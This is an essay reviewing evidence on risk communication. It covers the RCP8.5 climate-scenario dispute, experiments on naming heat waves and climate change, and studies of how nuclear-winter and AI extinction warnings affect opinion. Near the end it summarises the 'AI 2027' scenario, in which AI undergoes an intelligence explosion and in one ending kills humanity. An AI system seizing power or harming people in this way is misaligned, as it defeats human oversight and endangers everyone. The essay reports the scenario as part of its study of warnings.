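Researchers also had a legitimate reason to prefer a high-emissions scenario. The effects of strong warming stand out from natural variations in the weather, so a model needs fewer runs to show them. A study based on RCP8.5 could be sound science on how 4°C of warming would affect wheat or rivers, but it became misleading when a press release presented that warming as the expected outcome.

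In *Emissions*, a commentary in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Others had already criticized the scenario's assumptions, including two researchers who pointed out in 2017 that it would require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they called exceptionally unlikely.

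Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected on the day the commentary appeared. He noted that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had drawn support from an earlier piece by Hausfather with a similar argument. Later events showed that Mann was right to expect political use of the correction. But the error still needed correcting, with careful wording, and opponents could have found the weakness in RCP8.5 without Hausfather's help.

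Another defence of RCP8.5 was its fit to emissions. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that the total carbon dioxide emitted so far was within 1% of the scenario's. They argued that the scenario was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and so remained useful for studying physical risk. However, cumulative emissions can stay close to a scenario for years after annual emissions have diverged from it. Critics replied that when they applied the same method to a newer family of scenarios, two of the medium ones fitted near-term emissions much better than the successor to RCP8.5.

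The most convincing defence of RCP8.5 is that it lets researchers study severe warming, even if the emissions it assumes are unlikely. Some dangers appear only at high temperatures, and the climate could respond more strongly to emissions than the models' central estimates suggest. Warming also releases carbon dioxide and methane from natural stores, so moderate human emissions could have the effect of higher ones. Someone designing a sea wall has good reason to consider a bad case, as long as nobody presents it to the public as the expected one. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

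### From a scientific correction to an executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on how federal agencies use science. It lists the climate scenario RCP8.5 among its examples of misleading science under previous governments. The order describes RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, including the use of more coal than anyone could recover, and says scientists have warned against presenting it as likely.

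That is close to what Hausfather and Peters wrote. But the order criticizes the agencies for using RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, which is what researchers built it for. The order contains no example of an agency calling RCP8.5 likely.

The scientists had criticized how a scenario was described, but the rule that follows goes further and restricts when the government may use one. It directs agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are, which few climate scientists would oppose, and to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent". An agency that wants to study a dangerous but improbable flood could argue that the scenario is pertinent, but a cautious official might decide not to try.

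Trump raised the subject again a year later, writing on social media on 16 May 2026 that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues show that the IPCC had made no such admission and does not produce the scenarios. A separate international project designs them for climate modellers, and the IPCC later assesses the results. Several newspapers nonetheless repeated the claim that the IPCC had quietly changed its scenarios, and *The Australian* called them "apocalyptic forecasts".

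Scientists could fairly reply that RCP8.5 was a projection and not a forecast, but this was less persuasive because many researchers had spent years calling it "business as usual". They had treated it as the expected future, so opponents could dispute it as a forecast.

### What the new scenarios do

Trump's post was prompted by a paper by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. The researchers judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends.

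Scientists disagreed about how to describe the change in scenarios. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, insisted that a new set of scenarios for a new round of modelling was routine and had been expected for years. The timing was routine, but a published judgement that the old top scenario is implausible is more than a routine update. Hausfather, Peters and Forster wrote more plainly of the scenario's formal retirement in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

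On the other side, Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, counts a third scenario, SSP3-7.0, among those found implausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention only SSP5-8.5 when they give their verdict. Still, they define their new High scenario as having emissions "as high as plausible", and those emissions are lower than in SSP3-7.0, so Pielke's inference is reasonable. But they also warn that the real future may lie outside the range they chose, which counts against his inference.

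Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, which makes them comparable:

| Scenario | What it assumes | CO2 emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | No climate policy, heavy use of coal | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | No climate policy, slower growth | about 5,140 | 3.7°C |
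| High (new) | Governments roll back current policies | about 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium (new) | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | about 2,810 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Very Low (new) | Rapid cuts, with a brief rise above 1.5°C | about 310 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

Studying high warming remains worthwhile because the climate's response to given emissions is uncertain, as the ranges in brackets show. At the upper end of its range, the new High scenario brings 4.4°C by 2100, about as much as the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 in 2013. Even the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* warns that 4°C is still possible, though readers could easily conclude otherwise when they learn that the worst emissions scenario is gone.

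Only part of the fall in projected warming represents progress. The gap between SSP5-8.5 and the path that current policies imply is about 1.7°C, and Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of it to real reductions in emissions. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 had always been a worst case.

The new names describe emissions in plain words, which should prevent some of the old confusion. The designers have also dropped the hypothetical world without climate policy, so readers can no longer mistake "no policy" for "the present course". But the designers decline to give probabilities, because the available methods depend on judgements about which experts disagree. The IPCC's calibrated language does not provide these probabilities either, since it covers findings about the climate and not the choices of future governments. Officials who must plan for one future will probably treat Medium as the likely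 one, although Van Vuuren and colleagues say they should not.

### Observation and cost

After March 1988, opponents of the ozone treaty had to dispute measurements from balloons, aircraft and satellites, and anyone who doubted those measurements could check them against new ones the next Antarctic spring. Much of the fight over climate scenarios is about emissions in 2100, which nobody can measure, so critics of RCP8.5 could attack its coal assumptions for a decade without disputing any temperature measurements.

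Observation alone does not bring agreement. Warming has been measurable since at least 1988, when James Hansen testified to Congress, yet governments still argue about how fast to cut emissions. In Montreal, they agreed to cut CFCs before they had proof that CFCs were causing the ozone hole.

In 1986 the United States and Europe had the same scientific assessments and pictures but took opposite positions, largely according to what their chemical companies expected to gain or lose. This suggests that cost mattered at least as much as the evidence. After 1988, better evidence and better substitutes arrived together, so it is harder to say which did more to turn a halving of CFCs into a phase-out.

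Replacing CFCs meant changing what went into spray cans and refrigerators, and a few large companies made most of the supply. Fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy, and some countries depend on the income from selling them. A government that accepted Hansen's warning in 1988 had no cheap replacement for coal, so accepting it implied much higher costs than replacing CFCs did. This gave opponents more reason to fight and made each uncertainty in the scenarios more useful to them.

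For warnings of an intelligence explosion, the closest thing to the Halley Bay measurements is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which outsiders cannot fully check. The obvious remedy, slowing automated research, would make AI companies give up an advantage over their rivals, and nobody has found a substitute that would let them keep it.

Costs can change, however. Solar power was expensive when researchers designed RCP8.5, and its fall in price is one of the main reasons they now consider that scenario implausible. Some of that fall came after governments had created a market for solar power, as also happened with substitutes for CFCs.

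## Does giving a danger a memorable name change what people do?

Historians cannot separate the effect of the name "ozone hole" from that of the evidence that came with it. Experiments can isolate a name's effect by giving randomly chosen groups texts that differ only in the name. Researchers have done this mainly with names for climate change and heat waves, and have usually found little or no effect.

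### Other words for climate change

In 2019 the Guardian changed its style guide to favour "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" over "climate change", which it considered "too passive and gentle" (Young, 2025, *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*). The change rested on the assumption that readers respond to stronger words.

Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms. People found "climate change" and "global warming" the most concerning and "climate justice" the least, with "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in between. "Crisis" and "emergency" did not make the problem seem more urgent. The term had less effect on whether people would support climate policies or eat less red meat, although they were again least willing when the term was "climate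 justice". That term is about fairness as much as warming, so people may have been reacting to a different subject.

Familiarity may explain why the stronger terms did no better. When participants did not know a term, they generally expressed less concern and less support for policy. But the researchers did not randomly assign familiarity, only the terms themselves, so the lower concern and support may have another cause. For example, people who rarely follow the news may know fewer terms and also worry less.

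In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) tested the terms "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "climate change" in Twitter-style news posts. They also varied whether the posts covered damage such as wildfires, action such as states' climate plans, or both. The terms had no effect on fear, hope, support for policy or intended political action, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle*. "Climate emergency" made the posts seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. Posts about damage raised fear and lowered hope compared with posts about action. This shows that participants were paying enough attention to react to the posts, which makes the lack of response to the terms more convincing. Feldman told Grist that the researchers were "pretty surprised" by how little effect the terms had.

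The largest test covered ten climate terms, including "global boiling". *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) reports two experiments with 6,132 people in total, the first in 63 countries and the second with 1,601 people in the United States. Participants read a definition that used one of the terms and then said whether they would take action. Whichever term they read, about 74% were willing in the first experiment and about 57% in the second.

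When a study finds no effect, the reason is often just that its sample was too small. Goldwert and colleagues therefore also compared how well "no effect" and "some effect" explained their data, and found that the data strongly favoured "no effect". However, they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

One experiment tested a style of wording instead of a name. Critics worry that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without such terms. For example, some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on readers' views about matters such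 as losing control of AI or replacing human workers. To check that a single session could change opinions at all, the study had another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, and their views shifted substantially.

### Lucifer, Arnold and Anton

Heat waves allow a simpler test, because a warning can use a name or leave it out. In *How concerning is Lucifer?*, Summers, Taylor and colleagues asked 2,152 people in England and 1,981 in Italy to imagine receiving a warning the following summer. One group read about "Heatwave Lucifer", another about "Heatwave Arnold", and a third about "a heatwave". The Italian version gave the name to the anticyclone that brings the heat, as the Italian press does.

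In England, calling a heat wave "Lucifer" raised concern by about 5 points on a 100-point scale compared with giving it no name. In Italy, "Lucifer" made no difference, but people who read "Arnold" were about 2 points less concerned than the others. Italian media have named heat waves after figures from myth and ancient history for more than a decade, so "Arnold" may have sounded like a mild heat wave. Neither name changed how likely people in either country thought they were to protect themselves.

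The names did not change what people intended to do, and this is the stronger reason to doubt their usefulness. They also accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's concern. Even a small rise in concern would be worth having if it led people to close their curtains or check on a neighbour, because a national warning reaches millions of people and adding a name takes almost no effort.

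A German experiment found signs that a name could do harm. In *Effects of naming heatwaves on risk perception and protective behaviour*, Sprengholz, Bruckmann and Wolstein (2025) showed 272 adults aged 60 to 86 a fictitious newspaper warning about a heat wave. The warning called the heat wave Anton or Antonio for 178 of them and gave it no name for the other 94. People who read a name rated the risk about half a point lower on a seven-point scale and were less inclined to cool their homes beforehand. The two groups did not clearly differ in their intention to stay somewhere cool during the heat. The researchers had predicted that a name would increase both the perceived risk and the intention to take precautions.

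The evidence for a decrease is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had planned to test only for an increase and found the decrease in follow-up tests. A difference in perceived risk as large as theirs, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, which is not very rare when a study measures three outcomes. The participants had also volunteered for a panel on heat and answered earlier surveys about it, so one more warning may have affected them less than it would others. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that an ordinary first name makes older Germans more careful, but only a hint that it makes them less careful.

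Local habits could explain some of the differences between countries. British forecasters give first names to dangerous storms, but in Germany even harmless pressure systems have names. Sprengholz and colleagues suggest that people may have confused the two, or assumed that forecasters were watching a named heat wave more closely. Earlier experiments on American storms, which Summers and colleagues review, were no more encouraging. In one, naming a winter storm made no significant difference to how severe it seemed. In another, an unnamed tropical storm seemed slightly more severe than named ones. Both experiments used students, who may not react as other people do.

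### Heat wave Zoe

The most favourable evidence comes from a real, dangerous heat wave that Seville named Zoe in July 2022 as part of a new warning system. Two months later, researchers surveyed 2,022 adults across the south and other hot regions of Spain. About 6% remembered the name without prompting. These people were more likely to have taken steps against overheating, to have warned others and to trust their government's response to heat, according to Taipei Times (2024).

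The difference in behaviour was modest. Of five listed ways to avoid the heat, people who remembered the name reported using about 0.25 more, on average, than those who didn't. The difference was similar for three listed ways to warn or help others.

Even that difference may have nothing to do with the name. Someone who follows the weather closely, or looks after an elderly parent, is more likely both to remember "Zoe" and to take precautions. The study adjusted for age, gender, income and health, but this cannot remove the effect of an interest in heat. Taking precautions could also have led people to remember the name, because those who looked up how to stay cool would have come across it more often. Seville's campaign gave out safety advice along with the name, and the advice could have worked without the name.

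The survey questions add another difficulty. They asked what people had done in the last heat wave they remembered, which was not necessarily Zoe.

The researchers had included several regions outside the campaign as a comparison group that would not have heard the name. But national news carried the name there too, and almost as many people remembered it, so the researchers analysed everyone as one group.

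Hurricane research shows that such comparisons can mislead. A 2014 study found that hurricanes with female names did more damage than those with male names, and proposed that people took the female names less seriously. Critics pointed out that all hurricanes had female names between 1958 and 1979, when buildings were less able to withstand them. Summers and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the critics accounted for the period.

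### Names as a shared reference

Participants in the experiments on climate terms saw a name once and answered questions soon afterwards, so the experiments measured only immediate persuasion. Over time, a name may also keep an idea in circulation, let officials refer to it quickly, or group scattered findings into one problem. Legal Planet's *A Crisis in Climate Communications* (2025) argues that the choice of words matters even if it does not move people to act, and the experiments cannot refute this.

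These experiments also used dangers that already had names. Participants who read about an unnamed heat wave still read the word "heatwave", which told them what kind of event to expect. "Zoe" only distinguishes one heat wave from another, whereas "nuclear winter" named a kind of event for which most people had no word. The climate experiments compared a phrase everybody knew with alternatives to it. A fairer test for an unfamiliar model-based finding would compare a short name with the long description people would otherwise need, and measure what they remembered weeks later.

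Weather services provide the best evidence that professionals find names useful for quick reference. The US National Hurricane Center adopted alphabetical lists of storm names in 1953, and the World Meteorological Organization has coordinated naming internationally since the 1970s. Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands agree on a shared list each year, partly so that the media and emergency agencies give consistent warnings. Agencies would probably not have kept naming storms for decades if it did not help them, but this does not show how much it helps or whether it saves lives.

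People outside the agencies also use the names. A large share of social media messages about Storm Doris, which hit Britain in 2017, included its name. Traffic during its strongest winds was lighter than in a similar unnamed storm three years earlier, although other differences between the storms could explain that. The researchers in the Leeds experiments could not test whether a name helps a warning reach people who would otherwise miss it, because every participant received the warning.

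A name helps people refer to the same danger only if they all use it. In 2012 an Italian weather site called an anticyclone Scipione, while the Free University of Berlin called it Stefan. Someone searching for one name could easily have missed warnings that used the other. Heat waves also lack clear boundaries. The University of Leeds' *Should the UK name heatwaves like storms?* points out that forecasters may not know whether a long hot spell is one heat wave or several. The phrase "intelligence explosion" has a similar problem because people define it in more than one way.

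The history of "climate change" suggests that a name can become more alarming over time. In 2002 an adviser to President George W. Bush recommended the term as "less frightening" than "global warming". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had had the phrase in its name since 1988, although Young credits the adviser with coining it. By 2024, Americans in the experiment by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues rated "climate change" and "global warming" as the most concerning of the five terms. If "climate change" had remained less frightening, it should have scored well below "global warming".

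Other evidence suggests that the gap between the terms has narrowed. People used to be less likely to connect "climate change" than "global warming" with human activity, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change*. The Psychologist's *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"* (2020) reports that people used to believe in "climate change" more readily than in "global warming", but that the choice of words no longer seemed to matter. People probably learned what both terms referred to, so the wording mattered less. Unlike a new name such as "global boiling", a well-known one can bring to mind years of news and argument.

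A good name will not necessarily last. "Nuclear winter" and "ozone hole" are weak evidence that it will, because people have forgotten the names that failed. The heat wave Zoe had news coverage and a city's campaign behind it, yet two months later only 6% of those surveyed could recall the name unaided. Another 26% said they remembered it when the researchers asked about it directly, but some people say yes to such questions to be polite or because they are guessing.

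It is harder to find evidence that a name helps people see separate findings as one problem. "Nuclear winter" covered fires, smoke, temperatures and harvests, and gave Congress a short way to say what it wanted the Pentagon to study, but Congress could have ordered the same study under a longer title. The titles of the 2024 UN resolution and the 2025 National Academies review refer to the effects of nuclear war without using the phrase. The name may have made the subject easier to discuss, but the institutions did not need it to define their work.

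### Would officials react in the same way?

The participants in the climate, heat and AI experiments were members of the public. Officials have advisers, face the same danger repeatedly and must justify their decisions to others, so a name could affect them less at first and be more useful to them later. Some officials have adopted naming, as when the Greek, Israeli and Cypriot weather authorities jointly named a severe heat wave Cleon in 2023. They did so before the Zoe survey appeared in a journal, and the name does not show that they changed anything else about how they protect people from heat.

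*Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis*, a study in Psychological Science of the "Mad Cow" crisis in France, reports that people ate less beef in the months after many newspaper articles used the name "Mad Cow". Articles that used scientific names for the disease had no such effect. A government bureaucracy's actions on the disease, however, followed the use of the scientific names and not of "Mad Cow".

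In a laboratory part of the study, the name "Mad Cow" led people to choose based on emotion alone, while the scientific names led them to consider how likely they thought the harm was. The study is the strongest evidence that a vivid name can change behaviour. But it differs from the heat-wave experiments in ways that may matter: French shoppers saw the name in the news for months and could respond just by buying a different food.

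However, newspapers did not choose their words at random. They may have used "Mad Cow" for the most frightening stories, and the stories themselves, rather than the name, could explain some of the fall in beef consumption. The laboratory result makes it less likely that the stories explain all of it, but that result does not address the bureaucracy's response. Scientific names probably appeared most often when newspapers covered new research or an official report, and an agency might have acted on that news whatever the newspapers called the disease.

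## Do warnings of catastrophe change what people think about AI?

New names alone rarely change people's minds, unsurprisingly, since they give people little information. The content of a warning can change minds, sometimes within a minute. But most measured changes are small, and researchers have usually measured them right after people read or heard the warning.

### One minute on nuclear winter

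In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) surveyed 1,500 people in the UK and 1,500 in the US. Half of each national sample first spent a minute looking at two infographics about nuclear winter and the deaths it could cause. Everyone then read fictional news stories in which Russia detonates three nuclear weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over largely rural parts of Ukraine, and rated their support for several responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

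In both the US and the UK, about 18% of people who had seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike, compared with about 21% of those who had not. The counts were 131 and 158 in the US and 135 and 157 in the UK, out of 750 people in each group. Ingram calls the differences statistically significant, but neither country's difference is significant on its own in a standard two-sided test. With the two countries combined, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100.

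Ingram found larger effects among people who voted for the governing parties. Among US Democrats, support for a strike was 24.6% without the infographics and 15.8% with them. Among UK Conservatives, it was 33.3% without them and 22.3% with them. Democrats account for the whole US effect, since 30 fewer of them supported a strike with the infographics, while three more of all other Americans did. This could be a real difference between the parties, but researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find one with a large effect by chance.

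A more serious objection is that one infographic also showed how many people the explosions would kill directly. The people who saw it had also just estimated the deaths from blast, radiation and starvation, while the comparison group had done neither. Ingram therefore cannot tell whether the climate finding lowered support or whether thinking about any mass death for a minute would have done the same. A third group that saw only the direct deaths would have helped to separate these two explanations. Ingram asked everyone how much the risk of killing foreign civilians or causing a global famine had influenced them, but the report does not compare the two groups' answers. The report had also not been peer reviewed when ScienceAlert covered it.

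The survey still suggests that a model-based finding can affect people even when it comes with a caveat, since Ingram told participants that scientists disagree about the scale of nuclear winter. Lower support for retaliation could weaken deterrence, as American strategists feared in the 1980s.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often object that warnings of human extinction draw concern away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, recounts that *Nature*'s editors made this objection in 2023, when they urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

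Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short opening texts, about either existential threats from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

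In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale, the increase was about 0.3 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold about three would appear true by chance even if all were false.

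The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of distraction. In the second, people who saw the headlines rated the future impact of present harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, as the critics would predict. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The third is better evidence because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than one of each kind as in the second. However, half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so the results do not exclude some distraction in the UK.

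Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

The study is good evidence against the idea that people's worry about extinction replaces their worry about bias or job losses. But critics are often also concerned that extinction will displace these problems on institutions' agendas. A person can rate both dangers as very serious, but a parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing of the month on extinction has none left that month for biased hiring software. To test this concern, researchers would have to examine how legislatures, newspapers and research funders divide their time and money.

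Longer texts can change some opinions too. After reading warnings about AI, the 97 participants in a study by Hou and colleagues saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on responsibility for harm and on AI replacing human workers hardly changed, and the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. That last result is surprising because loss of control is central to many catastrophe warnings, but the group was small and answered different questions about it before and after reading. The result on AI's effect on society is more convincing because participants answered the same question both times.

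### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the talk with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses matched answers from 89 people who took the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

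The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50% to 70%. The survey offered only seven ranges to choose from, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher estimate afterwards, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave a higher estimate and two gave a lower one. But Kestin and Soares asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, and people impressed by the talk may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

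The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The before-and-after figures exclude 40 people who completed only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were less likely to complete the second survey, the reported average shift is too large.

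Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. Chance is a poor explanation for why 29 estimates rose and only 6 fell, because random changes would have gone in both directions about equally. Social pressure is a better explanation, though anonymous answers should have reduced it. Soares was also the speaker whose persuasiveness the survey measured, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it. The event shows that an hour of argument can alter the estimates of some people who chose to hear it. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so whether the change lasted is unknown.

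### Making a distant danger feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study, tests whether people care more about a danger once they have imagined it in their own lives. The researchers built an AI system that asks people about their circumstances, writes the beginning of a story in which a policy risk affects them, and suggests phrases as they continue it. The two risks were cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites, so the study bears on AI warnings only indirectly.

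The researchers compared people who wrote these stories with two other groups. One read an expert's story on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much answers vary from person to person.

| Topic and comparison | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
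|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites, compared with the expert's story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellites, compared with unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it clearly increased support for policy only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also increased the number of policy questions from two to seven between the experiments, so better measurement may explain part of the difference. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the subject, as at the Harvard event.

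Subtracting one comparison in the table from the other also suggests how well the expert's stories worked, which were the same for every reader. They made the risks feel roughly half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did, but barely changed support for science funding and raised support for satellite security by only about 0.13. "AI 2027" is also the same for every reader, though far longer and more detailed. If it works in a similar way, readers may feel that the danger is near without wanting any particular law.

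Personal stories could be more persuasive, but they could also mislead. A person who writes about losing their job to an automated laboratory learns nothing about how likely that is, yet the story's vividness may lead them to treat the scenario as a forecast.

### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Few researchers have tested messages about AI on lawmakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Neither that survey nor the 2025 study was an experiment.

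For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the rest gave only the think tank's background. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and a story raised it by 34%. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one, and according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), this was true regardless of party.

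Schiff and Schiff's experiment is valuable because the legislators' offices were handling ordinary email, not answering a survey. But it measured attention, and an office can engage with an email without believing it or drafting a bill. The experiment compared ethical and economic framings, so its results do not show how an office would respond to a warning of extinction, especially one from people its staff distrusted.

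### Fear needs a remedy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. According to the main theory of fear appeals, people first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and then whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they act to reduce the danger; otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

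Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so about 61% of people who received the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The effect was larger when people had to act only once. It was also larger when the message told people that the recommended action would work, which supports the theory's claim about remedies. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which gives little support to the theory's prediction that fear without a remedy drives people away.

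Much of this research concerns health, where frightened people can often protect themselves directly, for example by getting vaccinated. Nobody can prevent an intelligence explosion by changing their own habits. A worried reader can write to a politician, as Sagan invited readers of Parade to do, but the benefit of one letter is hard to see. A warning about AI may therefore change people's actions less than the average of 0.29 suggests. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same warning and adding a specific, credible remedy for only one. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues made that comparison.

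### Can extinction warnings build a movement?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings will not build the public movement that they think strong AI laws require. Politicians respond to issues that voters rank highly, and voters rank AI below problems such as war and unemployment. Extinction warnings cannot change this, they argue, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The paper recommends talking about jobs and children instead.

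In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages about AI and chose which they found most and least compelling. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

This is useful evidence for a campaign that can afford only one advertisement. But because participants had to choose between messages, their answers show how strong each message was compared with the others, not whether any of them would move people to act. Participants had to rank some messages above others even if they would have acted on all 18 or on none. A theme's score can also depend on individual messages, since each theme had only three. One message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and a better message about extinction might have scored higher than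 the ones tested.

The experiments count against part of the psychological explanation. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential threats raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe, which should not have happened if reminders of death made most people reject a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. *The As-If Machine* gives some support to their third reason. In that study, personal stories made risks feel closer, but this did not reliably increase support for policy.

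Their practical conclusion holds up better, because a movement needs people to act, not just believe. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. The Harvard audience was worried before it arrived, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who respond to talk of extinction are unusual in this way. But none of these results shows that messages about jobs or children would produce a lasting movement either.

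Trippenbach and colleagues' argument also depends on a campaign about everyday harms leading to laws that reduce catastrophic risk. They hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, will lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which would also help against larger dangers. They acknowledge that legislators might pass only age limits for chatbots.

The gap is wider for an intelligence explosion. Much of the danger that Chan and colleagues describe would come from systems that do research inside AI companies before the public can use them. A law that requires testing before release would not necessarily cover those systems, and a parent worried about chatbots has no obvious reason to ask for a law that does. A campaign about children could therefore succeed completely and still leave companies free to automate their research without disclosing it.

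## Did "AI 2027" and the warnings of 2026 change what governments did?

An experiment can detect a change of mind within minutes, but policy takes longer to change and can change for more reasons. "AI 2027" and the warnings of autumn 2026 got politicians' attention. The US vice president knew of the scenario, and dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of one researcher's post. Governments made some decisions about AI in those months, but rivalry with China or the real hacking incidents of summer 2026 explain most of them at least as well as the warnings do.

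### A story with a date in its title

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write "AI 2027", summarises the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially, which sets off an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond the best humans at almost everything, by early 2028. The US government notices early in 2027 and starts to treat AI companies like defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and stays almost level, and an arms race follows. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian.

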